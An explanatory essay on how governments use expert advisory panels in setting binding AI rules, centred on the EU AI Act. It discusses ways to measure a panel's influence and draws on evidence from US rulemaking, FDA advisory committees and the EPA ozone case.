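# Government expert panels and the content of binding AI rules

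## What is an expert advisory panel, and when is a technical rule binding?

An expert advisory panel is a group of specialists from outside the civil service whom a government appoints to advise on a rule. Governments have long used such panels for medicines, chemicals and air quality, and since the late 2010s for artificial intelligence (AI) as well. Suppose a law requires the developers of the most capable AI models to test them for dangerous abilities but does not name the tests. A panel of scientists recommends some, and an official then decides which ones the developers must run. If the official's list matches the panel's, the panel may have decided the content of the rule, or the official may have already chosen those tests and wanted scientists to endorse them.

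The difference matters most for binding technical rules, which are legally enforceable requirements with technical content, such as a threshold, a test, a document that a company must keep or a deadline for reporting an accident. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 contains many. It places duties on the providers of general-purpose AI models, such as large language models, which can perform many different tasks. Providers whose models pose "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale harm linked to the most capable models, must also assess and reduce that risk, but the Act leaves most of the method to later, more detailed texts. The AI Office, a department of the European Commission (the EU's executive), supervises providers of general-purpose models.

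### Kinds of panel

Some panels comment on rules that officials have drafted. The Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee, for example, has long advised the US Environmental Protection Agency on its pollution limits. Other panels draft the text themselves and submit it to officials for approval. Independent experts did this for the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary text published in July 2025 that providers of general-purpose models can follow to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act.

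A panel can also start work after the rule exists and advise on enforcement, such as whether a given model falls under the rule or how to measure what it can do. The EU's Scientific Panel does this. The European Commission's press release *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (June 2026) announced the appointment of 60 independent experts to the panel for two-year terms. It lists their main tasks as alerting the AI Office to systemic risks, advising on how to classify and evaluate models, and supporting market surveillance. The panel cannot rewrite the Act, but its advice on evaluation methods could still settle much of what a developer must do to meet a duty to evaluate.

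Panels that only assess the science have a less direct role in making rules. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the best-known example, reviews climate research and leaves policy to governments. Its findings can influence a legal limit, but another body has to set that limit.

These bodies differ from stakeholder forums, whose members represent particular interests. The Commission appointed one such forum, the Advisory Forum, on the same day as the Scientific Panel. Its members come from academia, civil society and industry, and standardisation bodies and several EU agencies hold permanent seats. An engineer from a trade association may know as much as any professor on an expert panel, but joins a forum to argue the association's case. *Recital 151* of the AI Act, by contrast, calls on the Scientific Panel's members to work impartially and objectively.

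The two kinds of body overlap in practice. The Commission expects "independent technical expertise" from the forum as well, and people with no stake in the outcome can still argue for a policy they favour. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) borrows a distinction from the study of science policy between an "issue advocate", who brings evidence that narrows the choice towards one option, and an "honest broker", who brings evidence that widens it. Either body can include people in both roles. The paper examines 2,664 public comments that people and organisations sent to US agencies on 40 AI-related proposals and requests for information. For comments of equal length, businesses supplied less evidence than others, and universities, government bodies and civil society groups cited more research and law. An official who hears only from the regulated industry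 may therefore miss much of the relevant research, even though the industry knows its own products best.

### Degrees of bindingness

Expert advice can end up in texts with very different legal force. The table sets out how the main types work in the EU.

| Text | Who adopts it | What a developer faces for not following it |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments | Fines, and orders to correct or withdraw the product |
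| Secondary legislation | The Commission, under powers that a statute grants | The same kinds of penalty, where the statute provides for them |
| Harmonised standard | European standardisation bodies, at the Commission's request | No penalty for departing from the standard, but the developer must prove in some other way that it obeys the law |
| Code of practice | Experts and other participants, in a process that the AI Office organises | No penalty for refusing to sign, but the developer must show "alternative adequate means" of compliance |
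| Official guidelines | The Commission | No penalty for the departure itself, but a higher risk of a dispute with the enforcer |
| Voluntary commitment | The company | Bad publicity, unless a regulator has made the commitment binding |

Penalties at the top of this scale can be heavy. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, gave the AI Office new powers over most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The Office can fine a company that breaks the Act, and can add a periodic penalty of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover for each day the company then ignores an order to comply. Separate provisions cover fines for the models themselves.

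Officials put much of the technical detail in secondary legislation because they can revise it without a new statute. In the United States, secondary legislation takes the form of agency rules. According to Tran and colleagues, an agency publishes a proposed rule, invites comments from anyone, and must consider them before it issues the final version. In the EU, the Commission adopts delegated and implementing acts. It set out the arrangements for the Scientific Panel in an implementing act, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025). It can also use a delegated act to change the compute threshold, the amount of training computation above which the law presumes that a model poses systemic risk. The change takes effect unless the Parliament or the Council objects within three months, and either can extend that period.

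A harmonised standard creates what lawyers call a presumption of conformity. According to the European Commission, if a product meets a standard that the EU has listed in its Official Journal, the law presumes that the product also meets the legal requirements that the standard covers. The Commission starts the process with a formal request but, according to its *General FAQ*, does not write the standard. For AI, that job falls mainly to a committee called JTC 21, whose members come from industry, society and academia and join through their national standards bodies. They are experts, but governments do not appoint them as advisers, so JTC 21 is not an expert panel in the sense used here.

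A voluntary text can be binding in practice when following it is the easiest way to prove compliance. A provider that must assess systemic risk and signs the Code of Practice knows roughly which assessments and documents the AI Office expects, and the Commission has said that its enforcement will focus on whether signatories follow the code. A provider that refuses to sign has to devise its own method, document it, and persuade the Office that it is adequate, probably while answering more requests for information. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it has to show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. Signing is not conclusive proof of compliance, but it is likely to be easier for most companies. The people who write the tests in such a code therefore decide a good part of what the statute requires, although no parliament voted on those tests.

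The strength of this pull depends on the surrounding law. Makers of certain products that contain high-risk AI (the Act's category for systems in sensitive uses) may skip an outside assessor only if they have applied harmonised standards, or substitutes adopted by the Commission, for every relevant requirement. Otherwise they must pay for a third-party assessment. The 2026 amendments kept that condition but removed the Commission's power to give a code of practice "general validity" throughout the EU, a status that on one reading would have ruled out every other way of proving compliance. The amendments also postponed the main duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Legislators were evidently unwilling to enforce these duties before the voluntary standards were ready. The stated reasons included delays in preparing the standards and in setting up national authorities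 and assessment bodies.

Guidelines and commitments can also gain legal effect. The Act requires national governments to take the Commission's guidelines into account when they enforce their rules on penalties. If a company under investigation by the AI Office offers commitments to correct the problem, the Office can now make those commitments binding by decision and fine the company for breaking them.

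### What governments do with expert advice

Most of the vocabulary for this subject comes from Carol Weiss, an American sociologist who wrote about the use of research in government from the 1970s on, and Christina Boswell, a political scientist at the University of Edinburgh. In *The Political Uses of Expert Knowledge* (2009), Boswell distinguishes three uses of expert knowledge.

Instrumental use means using expert advice to decide what a rule says. For example, an official who does not know how to test whether a model can help someone write malicious software asks a panel and puts the panel's test into the rule.

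A rule-maker makes legitimising use of experts when it uses them to show that it is competent and entitled to decide, whatever they advise. Legitimacy here means a widespread belief among the people subject to a power that its holder exercises it rightfully (Abiri 2026, *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*). Suppose a parliament is debating whether a new AI agency or the existing telecoms regulator should supervise AI models. If the agency announces a panel of famous scientists, the announcement helps its case before the panel has given any advice.

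In substantiating use, a rule-maker cites expert advice to support a position it already holds. For example, a minister who has decided against compulsory outside audits quotes a panel's remark that auditing methods are immature. The advice lends authority to a particular policy, whereas in legitimising use it lends authority to the institution. The content of the advice matters more in substantiating use, because the minister needs a passage that supports the policy.

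Weiss had already described many of the same uses under other names. *Using Science as Evidence in Public Policy* (2012), a National Research Council report on how American policymakers use social science, summarises her scheme. Her "tactical" use, citing research to support or attack a proposal, is close to Boswell's substantiating use. According to AcaWiki's summary of her 1979 article, *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization*, Weiss also gave examples of agencies allying themselves with well-known researchers to gain prestige, or using research to deflect criticism. Boswell would call these uses legitimising.

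Weiss was sceptical about instrumental use, in which commissioned research settles a decision. She argued that this requires many conditions to hold at once. There must be a well-defined decision, people with the authority to make it, and an issue that depends at least partly on information. The findings must be clear, arrive in time, and not conflict with strong political interests. Weiss was writing about social research in general. A panel that a regulator appoints to advise on one rule is better placed, because the decision and the decision-maker are known from the outset. The condition about political interests is harder to meet in AI, where a test or a threshold can cost large companies money.

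Weiss thought that research more often works slowly, through what she called "enlightenment". Ideas gradually shape how officials define a problem and which options they consider, and nobody can trace the result to one report. A panel might fail to get a single test adopted but still lead a ministry to think of AI in terms of levels of risk, so that the next law, years later, starts from that idea. Boswell counts this as a form of instrumental use, since the advice eventually changes policy. Weiss warned that the process could also amount to "endarkenment", because many of the ideas that spread this way are oversimplified or wrong.

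### Two views of why governments convene panels

On one view, panels supply knowledge that officials lack. Boswell acknowledges that officials usually describe their own use of research this way, and the argument is strong for AI. The technology changes faster than the evidence about its effects, and regulated firms are often best placed to produce the technical knowledge that regulators need. Without independent scientists, an official choosing a test might have to rely on the companies being tested. The 2026 amendments to the AI Act follow this reasoning by allowing the AI Office to appoint outside experts to provide "specific expertise or knowledge".

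The rival view is that governments convene panels to make a political choice look technical. Boswell takes this view seriously because governments regularly disregard research findings, including those they paid for, yet keep commissioning more research. The usual explanations for the neglect are that electoral pressure wins, that officials lack the time or skill to absorb the research, or that the research is too abstract to help. Each may explain why governments disregard research, but none explains why they keep commissioning it. Their behaviour makes sense if they value consulting experts partly for the signal it sends.

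Evidence from US rulemaking shows that a citation is poor evidence of influence. Tran and colleagues report a study by Love of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023. In about two-thirds of the cases where an agency cited a public comment, the binding text did not change. Love argues that agencies cite comments to build a record that will stand up in court while keeping their freedom over policy. The study covers public comments, not advice from panels, and an agency that explains why it rejected a comment may have considered it honestly.

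Another objection is that a panel of computer scientists has no special authority to decide how much risk is acceptable. Experts can estimate how often a model will give dangerous help to a malicious user, but how often is too often depends on how people weigh safety against the benefits of the technology. If a government presents the resulting threshold as a scientific finding, it hides that choice. This is an objection to how governments use experts more than to experts themselves. *Expertise, Policy-making and Democracy*, an introduction to these debates, starts from the premise that well-functioning democracies need experts.

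One panel can do both jobs. In *The return of the expert*, Boswell (2020) found all three of her uses of expertise in the British government's response to Covid-19. Ministers needed advice on lockdown, testing and intensive-care beds, because bad decisions would soon show in the death figures. They also appeared beside scientists at daily press conferences, and people on different sides used scientific claims to support their positions. Boswell noticed a further motive, which she compared to an insurance policy, because the government could blame the advice if things went wrong.

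The uses can depend on one another. A panel lends credibility only as long as people believe its advice counts, so a government that wants the credibility has some reason to adopt at least part of the advice. Experts face a similar tension. *Walking the tightrope* (2021), an Evidence & Policy post on experts in global poverty policy, describes them as drawing legitimacy from both neutral technical knowledge and political usefulness, and as constantly having to balance the two. Selective quotation can also have unintended effects. The National Research Council points out that when officials argue from evidence, their opponents find it harder to ignore evidence, which over time leaves more room for science in the debate.

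This makes the uses hard to tell apart from outside. The same report concludes that the boundaries between them blur, and that even officials probably could not say exactly how they used a piece of advice. Any test of a panel's influence has to rely on drafts, dates and published reasons, because motives cannot be observed.

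## How can a panel's influence on a rule be told apart from its use to justify the rule?

To judge a panel's influence, a researcher can ask what the rule would have required if the panel had never met. Four tests help to answer that question:

- Timing: had the government settled the content before the panel met?
- Text: did the wording or the numbers move towards the panel's advice?
- Rivals: did anyone else ask for the same change?
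- Reasons: does the government credit the advice in its official explanation, and for what?

### An invented example

Suppose a ministry publishes a draft rule that gives AI developers 15 days to report a serious incident. It then convenes a panel, which recommends 2 days, and the final rule sets a deadline of 3 days. The deadline moved 12 of the 13 days between the draft and the panel's recommendation, or about 92%.

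The panel could have influenced the deadline, because the ministry had not yet fixed it when the panel met. If nobody else asked for a shorter deadline, and the ministry explains that it shortened the deadline because the panel showed that companies often overwrite the relevant logs within a week, then the panel very probably changed the rule.

Now suppose a trade body had asked for 3 days. Its members already had to report cyberattacks within 3 days under another law, and they wanted a single deadline. The final rule matches the trade body's request exactly and differs from the panel's by a day. The ministry may have followed the panel but allowed companies a little more time, or it may have followed the trade body and ignored the panel. The rule still moved 12 of the 13 days toward the panel's recommendation, but this is now much weaker evidence that the panel caused the change.

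Some made-up probabilities show how much lobbying for the same change can weaken the evidence that a panel influenced a rule. Suppose a researcher initially thinks the ministry is equally likely to have followed the panel or ignored it. If the ministry followed the panel, the chance of a final deadline of about 3 days is 80%. If it ignored the panel and nobody else wanted a change, the chance is only 10%. A 3-day deadline should then raise the researcher's confidence that the ministry followed the panel from 50% to 89% (0.8 / (0.8 + 0.1)). But if the trade body was lobbying for 3 days, a ministry that ignored the panel might have a 60% chance of setting that deadline anyway. The researcher's confidence should then rise only to 57% (0.8 / (0.8 + 0.6)).

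More detail can separate the two explanations. If the trade body first asked for 3 days a month after the panel published its report, it may have been reacting to the panel. A provision that only the panel wanted would also help. Perhaps the panel advised that the 3 days should start when a company first suspects an incident, while the trade body wanted them to start when the incident is confirmed. If the final rule starts them at suspicion, that strengthens the case that the panel influenced it.

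### How often drafts change anyway

The text test needs a baseline, because officials revise drafts for many reasons. In *Who Gets Heeded?*, Fan and Yao (2026) compared proposed and final rules from 29 rulemakings at the US Environmental Protection Agency. They split the proposals into 12,243 obligations, such as a deadline or a duty to monitor emissions. Public commenters had addressed only 684 of these. Yet the agency revised or dropped 51.5% of the obligations with fewer than five commenters, nearly all of which had none.

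Obligations that five or more commenters addressed changed more often, 69% of the time. But when Fan and Yao compared obligations within the same rulemaking, the difference could have been due to chance. Some rules may both attract more comments and change more. Fan and Yao suggest that most revisions had other causes, such as review by the White House budget office, second thoughts among the agency's technical staff, statutory deadlines or the threat of litigation.

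Other counts also find a great deal of change, although they define it differently. Leahey states the result in the title of *Only One-Third of Proposed Regulatory Obligations Survive to the Final Rule*. *DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026) finds that 57% of proposed provisions survive, with or without changes. It is therefore quite ordinary for a provision to change after a panel has discussed it.

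The direction of a change is more informative than the fact that the text changed. Fan and Yao found that the agency revised 68% of the obligations that at least one commenter supported and 62% of those that at least one commenter opposed, a difference that could be due to chance. Comments may have drawn officials' attention to a provision without affecting how they revised it. A panel could have the same effect, so the test is whether the text moved towards the panel's advice. For example, a cut in a deadline from 15 days to 3, after a panel has asked for 2, is much better evidence of influence than a change alone.

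It also matters whether the change affects what anyone has to do. Fan and Yao first used software that scores how similar two passages are, and it classed 58 of the most discussed obligations as edited without any change of substance. They then read the passages themselves, asking whether a regulated party would behave differently under the final version, and put only 15 obligations in that class. "Within 3 days" and "within 3 working days" look almost identical, but the second can give a company an extra weekend.

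Counting a panel's accepted suggestions can overstate its influence on a rule. Shapiro, in *When Will They Listen?*, found that US agencies made changes in response to more than half of the comments that only asked for clearer language, but did so significantly less often for comments that asked for a policy change. A panel that gets 30 clarifications into a rule may have made the rule easier to read without changing what it requires.

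### Who else wanted the change

The content of an AI rule can have many possible sources other than the panel. Tran and colleagues examined 2,664 comments on AI, after removing very short comments, near-identical letters and supplementary files from an initial 13,698. Those comments give some idea of how much technical material reaches regulators without a panel.

In comments of equal length, universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did. Around 42% of all research citations were to preprints, papers that have not yet been peer reviewed. So if a panel recommends a test from a paper published last month, the regulator may already have the paper in its docket, the public file a US agency keeps on each proposal or request for information.

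The study measured what commenters supplied but could not measure what regulators did with it, partly because many of the proposals and requests had not led to any regulation. It does show why the rivals test requires reading the docket as well as the panel's report. Separate recommendations may also come from the same source. In the study, 38 commenters accounted for 55% of all citations to work by a commenter's own organisation. A scientist's panel could recommend a test that their university also recommends in a public comment, and an official might mistake this for independent agreement.

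The test is also harder to apply when a panel has allies. Dwidar (2021), in *Diverse Lobbying Coalitions and Influence in Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking*, studied comments that organisations signed jointly on nearly 350 US rules proposed between 2005 and 2015. Agencies favoured recommendations from coalitions that combined different types of organisation. If a panel, a consumer group and a trade body all ask for the same deadline, the breadth of support may be what persuades the ministry. The panel may then have been necessary but not sufficient, and it makes little sense to credit only one of the three.

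### What official credit is worth

In Love's study of US federal rules, *Hearing, Not Heeding* (2026), about two-thirds of citations came with no change in the binding text, so counting citations is an unreliable way to measure influence. According to Tran and colleagues, agencies often cited comments they later rejected, particularly those from well-resourced groups.

This weakens studies that use citations to measure influence. For example, in *Why Comment?*, Kinnard (2026) examined which comments from members of Congress the US Securities and Exchange Commission cited in its final rules, for rules proposed between 2010 and 2022. The Commission was no more responsive to committee chairs and members of the majority party than to other members, but it was more responsive to higher-quality comments. Kinnard may have identified the comments the Commission thought worth answering rather than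 those that changed a rule.

An agency's reply to a comment is much more useful for judging influence than the fact that the agency cited the comment. Spangher and colleagues collected 42.3 million comments and 22,400 final rules from 44 US agencies, and used language models to match comments with the agencies' replies and with the final text. Agencies agreed with 25% of the comments they answered, partly agreed with 11% and disagreed with 35%. The table shows how often a comment's wording then entered the rule.

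| Agency's reply to the comment | How often the comment's wording entered the rule |
|---|---|
| Agreed | 74% |
| Partly agreed | 53% |
| Disagreed | 2.6% |
| Only acknowledged it | 2.5% |

Human readers checked 51 cases in which the model had found direct borrowing and confirmed about 80% of them. These results fit Love's fairly well. Agencies often cite comments they are rejecting, but when an agency says it agrees with a comment, it has usually changed something. Even then, the comment may not have caused the change, because the commenter may have asked for what the agency already intended to do.

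So the reasons test has to require specific reasons. A ministry could say it "benefited from the advice of leading scientists" even if the panel changed nothing. If it says it "reduced the period from 15 days to 3 because the panel showed that companies overwrite their logs", a researcher can check the change, its source and the argument for it.

A government's silence about a panel is harder to interpret. Boswell (2014), in *Research impact on policy-making is often understood in instrumentalist terms*, argues that governments are keenest to publicise research when its value to them is symbolic. An official who uses research to improve a policy cares whether the policy works, and gains little by announcing where the idea came from. On this view, officials give the most praise to the panels that had the least influence. Boswell's evidence comes from immigration policy in Britain, Germany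 and the European Commission, and she accepts that the pattern may be weaker in more technical fields. US agencies also have a legal reason to explain their changes, because courts expect them to respond to significant comments.

What a government publicises can still help to identify how it is using a panel. Boswell (2008), in *The Political Functions of Expert Knowledge*, suggests that legitimising use goes with wide publicity for the experts' involvement, and substantiating use with selective publicity for findings that support the government's position. She also looks at how closely the experts' work is tied to decisions. If the ministry's drafting team wrote the panel's questions and read its working papers, it probably wanted answers. Legitimising use is more likely if the panel chose its own topics and reported to the press office.

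Boswell also expects organisations that the public judges by results to have more reason to use research to improve their work than those judged mainly by their statements and decisions. A regulator that has to handle the incident reports itself will suffer if the deadline is unworkable, but a ministry that passes the law and leaves enforcement to others may not.

### From public comments to panels

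The percentages in these studies of public comments cannot be applied to panels. Anyone can send comments to an agency, which may have to answer them. A government invites a panel, often before it has a draft, and may find it awkward to ignore advice it asked for. That could make panels more influential than commenters. But the government also chooses the panel's members, so its agreement with them is less surprising than an agency's agreement with commenters.

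The methods carry over to AI rules. A researcher can separate acknowledgement of a panel from changes in binding text, compare those changes with how often drafts change anyway, and examine each obligation separately. Examining each obligation is especially important for long AI laws, because a panel might have influenced only the reporting deadline.

### Why agreement proves little

Governments tend to appoint experts whose views they already know. A minister who wants short deadlines can find respected engineers who have argued for them, and their report will support the minister's plan even if everyone has acted honestly. Tran and colleagues cite a similar point that the political scientist Daniel Carpenter makes about industry influence: the fact that a rule matches one group's preferences does not prove that the group captured the regulator.

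Experts may also adjust their advice to what they expect the ministry to accept. A panel that privately favours a 1-day deadline may recommend 2 days because it thinks the ministry would dismiss 1 as unrealistic. Its advice then looks successful partly because the panel had already made the concession. Similarly, the ministry can publish a draft that is laxer than it intends the final rule to be, so that it appears to listen when it later tightens the rule.

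The share of recommendations that a government accepts is a poor measure of a panel's influence, because the government may have already planned to do what the panel recommended. Suppose two panels each make 20 recommendations. The government accepts 18 from the first panel, but it had already planned 16 of them. It accepts only 6 from the second, none of which it had planned. The first panel has a 90% acceptance rate but changed at most 2 of the government's decisions, while the second has a 30% rate and may have changed as many as 6. A better measure is how often the government accepts advice that departs from its earlier position, particularly when accepting it is costly or embarrassing.

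### Influence that leaves no trace

A panel can also influence a rule without changing its published text. Suppose officials consider requiring developers to publish full details of every dangerous ability they find in a model. The panel points out that this would give instructions to criminals, and the officials abandon the idea before they publish a draft. The panel has prevented a serious mistake, but the published draft and the final rule are identical on this point, so the text test would wrongly suggest that the panel did nothing.

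Panels may often influence a rule before the public sees a draft. Sant'Ambrogio and Staszewski argue that US agencies make many of their most important decisions well before they publish a proposed rule, when they are generally most open to alternatives and most in need of outside information. Open Casebook's *Rulemaking (APA Section 553)* likewise describes a process that starts long before the public notice, with a good deal of outside influence. A panel that meets early is therefore better placed to change the rule, but its influence is harder to study.

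Officials may drop an idea without consulting anyone because they expect the panel to object. There is some evidence of such anticipation in public consultation. The *Chapter 5 Conclusion* of a study of US rules and environmental justice (how fairly policies distribute environmental harm) reports that agencies were more likely to add a discussion of environmental justice when comments raised it. But where the agency had already discussed it in the draft, rules with more comments were less likely to change. One explanation is that the agency had foreseen the scrutiny and prepared its position.

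A panel can also protect a provision. If companies lobby to remove the 3-day deadline and the ministry quotes the panel to defend it, the ministry is making substantiating use of the advice. But without the panel, the ministry might have removed the deadline. If so, the panel influenced the rule by keeping its text unchanged, and the only way to detect that influence is to find out how close the ministry came to giving in.

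When a panel criticises passages in a published draft and the government keeps them, the panel probably had little effect on those passages. If the panel met before any draft existed, a researcher needs internal options papers, leaked drafts or interviews to say much about its influence.

### What the records leave out

Each type of official document helps with some of the tests and has gaps of its own.

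| Record | What it can show | What is usually missing |
|---|---|---|
| Recitals (the numbered reasons at the start of an EU law) | The purposes that legislators agreed to state | Who proposed a provision, and which alternatives lost |
| Explanatory memorandum (the Commission's note with a proposed law) | Whom the Commission consulted and how it describes its use of the advice | Changes that the Parliament and the Council made later |
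| Preamble (the explanation that a US agency publishes with a rule) | Replies to significant comments and reasons for changes | Decisions from before the proposal, and reasons that might fail in court |
| Public docket | Who asked for what, and when | Informal contacts that nobody filed |
| Bill analysis (a summary that legislative staff write, as in California) | The arguments, and the declared supporters and opponents at each stage | Private negotiations over amendments |
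| Expert-group register | The members and often the dates of meetings | Why the government chose those people |
| Minutes | The topics and the agreed conclusions | Who said what, and conversations outside the meeting |
| Successive drafts | When a requirement first appeared, changed or vanished | Who wanted the change, and any versions from before the first public draft |
| Comment files of standards bodies | Each proposed edit and the committee's decision on it | Full reasons, and often any access for outsiders |

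Successive drafts are the most useful sources for the timing and text tests, and dockets and comment files are the most useful for the rivals test. A researcher usually has to combine several sources. For example, the dates in a register show whether the panel had already met when a new deadline first appeared in a draft.

Even a large public docket can be hard to use. According to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, commenters in the United States do not have to disclose who they are, and agencies have no duty to check. A researcher may therefore mistake comments from one organisation for comments from several rivals. EDGI's *What Happens to a Public Comment After It Is Submitted* describes how agency staff and contractors also cut long comments into pieces and sort them by the part of the rule they concern. The agency can then answer many commenters at once, which makes it difficult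 to trace a change in the rule to one of them.

Agencies sometimes issue a rule without publishing a proposal first. A separate GAO review found that, outside the pandemic years, US agencies issued between two and ten major rules a year this way between January 2013 and January 2025. They usually invited comments, but only after issuing the rule. The practice has since become more common at some agencies. *Access Denied* (Minovi and Choiniere, 2025) reports that 182 of roughly 600 final rules issued by six science agencies in the first six months of the second Trump administration skipped the public notice and comment period. A panel may have advised on some of those rules, but without a published proposal, the text test has no draft to compare with the final rule.

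## How often do regulators in other fields follow their expert panels?

The best counts of how often regulators follow their expert panels come from drug regulation. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which drugs to approve for sale, and before a difficult decision it can ask a committee of outside experts to vote. The FDA does not have to follow the vote, but it usually does.

Zhang, Schwartz and Ross examined 376 FDA advisory committee meetings with votes from 2008 to 2015 in *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (2019). The FDA went against its committee 22% of the time, and less often when the members agreed with one another, as Fierce Biotech reported in *FDA goes against AdComm votes 22% of the time, study finds*.

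Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, collected the minutes of 409 committee meetings on prescription drugs from 2010 to 2021. Of the 298 votes they could compare with what the FDA later did, 262 (88%) matched. Most of those 298 votes concerned new drugs, and the results for new drugs depend heavily on when one looks.

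| Committee's vote on a new drug | FDA's position one year later | FDA's position in November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| For approval | Approved 127 of 149 (85%) | Approved 142 of 147 (97%) |
| Against approval | Had not approved 58 of 66 (88%) | Had not approved 40 of 60 (67%) |

The November 2022 column leaves out eight votes that a later vote on the same drug had replaced.

One year after the votes, the FDA and its committees disagreed about 30 drugs, including 22 that the committees had supported but the FDA had not approved. By November 2022 they disagreed about 25 drugs, including 20 that the FDA had approved despite the committees' opposition. This change helps explain why the two studies seem to contradict each other. Zhang and colleagues, who stopped counting after a year, found the FDA more cautious than its advisers, whereas Daval and colleagues found it more willing to approve.

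When the FDA approves a drug after a negative vote, it has not always overruled its committee. The median time to approval was 700 days after a negative vote, compared with 74 days after a positive one, and new evidence may have arrived in the meantime. One committee voted to defer a decision on using pembrolizumab, a cancer drug, against a type of breast cancer until a trial had finished. The FDA waited for the results and then approved that use. A simple comparison of the vote with the final decision would count this as a disagreement, even though the FDA followed the advice. Committees also advised waiting for trial results on two other cancer drugs, selinexor and olaparib, but the FDA approved both before it had those results.

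### Why agreement overstates influence

The FDA's committees supported 147 of the 207 new drugs in the November 2022 column, so the agency would have agreed with them 71% of the time if it had approved every drug without looking at the votes. The actual agreement rate for those drugs was 88%, which is much less impressive compared with 71% than with zero.

The 40 drugs that the FDA kept off the market after a negative vote are more informative, since approval was the usual outcome. But the FDA's own reviewers may have shared the committee's doubts. Daval and colleagues suggest that the advisers may have persuaded the agency or predicted what it was going to do anyway, or that the agency may have organised the committee to favour the decision it wanted. The data cannot separate these explanations because they do not include what the reviewers thought before the vote.

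There is a little evidence on whether the FDA chooses agreeable advisers. *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021* looked at 88 meetings, at which about half of the 1,315 participants were temporary members. If the agency had filled the temporary seats with allies, their votes should have matched its decisions more often than those of permanent members. Temporary members' votes did match more often, at 87.5% compared with 80.7% for permanent members, but the gap could easily be due to chance. The comparison would also miss any bias in how the FDA chose the permanent members.

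The FDA has more control over whether a committee meets at all. The division reviewing a drug usually decides whether to call one, according to Relias Media's *More Transparency Might Bolster Trust in FDA Advisory Committees*. Daval and colleagues found that the number of meetings fell from 50 in 2012 to 18 in 2021. They cite an earlier study in which the share of new drugs that went to a committee before approval fell from over half in 2010 to 6% in 2021. The FDA's vaccine committee declined to endorse a third dose of Pfizer's Covid-19 vaccine for the general population, and a few months later the agency authorised the dose without calling the committee back. An agreement rate leaves out decisions like this, where the regulator could have expected unwelcome advice and did not ask for it.

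The FDA also gains credibility from its committees. It publicly cited supportive votes when it authorised a Covid-19 vaccine for children and when it moved to withdraw Makena, a drug for preventing premature birth. *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, a review of earlier research, takes the findings of Daval and colleagues as a sign that the agency uses committees to gain public legitimacy and avoids reconvening them before controversial reversals. That is plausible, but Daval and colleagues also mention practical reasons for the decline in meetings, including the resources needed to prepare for them and greater reliance on internal reviews.

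Whatever its reason for convening a committee, a regulator can damage its reputation by ignoring the committee's advice. The FDA did so in 2021 when it approved aducanumab, a treatment for Alzheimer's disease, after its advisers had voted almost unanimously against it. Regulators who remember the episode may think harder before overruling another committee.

### A duty to explain: the American ozone limit

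Some regulators are legally required to give reasons when they depart from their expert panel's advice. The best-known example is the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which sets national limits for ozone and other pollutants under the Clean Air Act and must review them every five years. Congress created the Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee in 1977 to recommend changes to these limits. If the EPA differs from the committee in any important respect, it must explain why, both when it proposes a limit and when it issues the final one.

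The duty faced a serious test over ozone, which can cause breathing problems and worsen asthma. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, recounted the history in *State of Mississippi v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2013). Since 1997 the health limit had been 0.08 parts per million (ppm), averaged over eight hours. In October 2006 the committee's 23-member ozone panel unanimously advised a new limit between 0.060 and 0.070 ppm. In March 2007 the committee wrote again, saying that "overwhelming scientific evidence" supported a limit no higher than 0.070 ppm.

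In July 2007 the EPA proposed a range of 0.070 to 0.075, which overlapped with the committee's range only at 0.070, the highest limit the committee would accept. In March 2008 the EPA chose 0.075, which on paper was halfway between the old limit of 0.08 and the committee's maximum.

The EPA admitted that its figure was above the recommended range and defended it on two grounds. First, it considered the evidence of harm at low concentrations too uncertain. In the most important laboratory experiments, a researcher, Adams, had exposed 30 healthy volunteers to ozone and measured their breathing. At 0.06 ppm, at most six lost 10% or more of their lung function, the level of loss that the EPA considers harmful to people with asthma. Adams had tested nothing between 0.06 and 0.08 ppm. One scientist on the committee had called the number of data points "pitiful", and another thought that the results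 at 0.06 ppm might reflect normal variation. Second, the EPA argued that science could not determine exactly where to draw the line, so the choice was a public health judgement that the law left to the head of the agency.

Mississippi and industry groups sued because they thought the limit was too strict, while other states and environmental groups sued because they thought it was too weak. Lisa Jackson, who became head of the EPA in 2009, also thought it was too weak, according to Lazarus (2013), and began to reconsider it. The agency dropped that effort in September 2011, and the lawsuits resumed.

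In July 2013 the court upheld the limit of 0.075 ppm. It distinguished scientific conclusions from judgements about acceptable risk. If the committee had concluded that 0.070 ppm was likely to harm people, the EPA would have needed a sound scientific reason to disagree, not just a general reference to uncertainty. Or it could have accepted the science and explained why it still preferred another limit on policy grounds. But the committee had never said whether it recommended 0.070 ppm because ozone causes harm at that level or because it wanted a wider margin of safety. The court therefore treated the disagreement as one of policy, on which the EPA had the last word.

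The duty to respond therefore gave the committee no veto over the limit, but it did make the EPA explain its disagreement in enough detail for opponents to attack and judges to examine. Most governments have to do far less when they reject advice. The duty also made the committee's wording matter, because the EPA would have found it much harder to set aside "Ozone at 0.070 ppm will harm some children with asthma" than "the limit should be no higher than 0.070 ppm".

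Judges have sometimes sent limits back to the EPA. In 2009 the same court faulted the agency for not adequately explaining why it had rejected the committee's recommendations on fine particles, such as soot. The 2013 ruling also sent back a separate ozone limit, meant to protect crops and other vegetation. The committee and the EPA's own staff had wanted to measure ozone cumulatively over a season, because that better reflects the damage to plants. The EPA agreed about the biology but used the eight-hour health limit. The court objected that the agency had never said how much protection vegetation needed, which the Act required it to do. This breached a different duty from the duty to respond to the committee, although the committee's advice helped to expose the problem. Even then, the EPA only had to reconsider and explain its decision better, and could in principle have set the same limit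 again.

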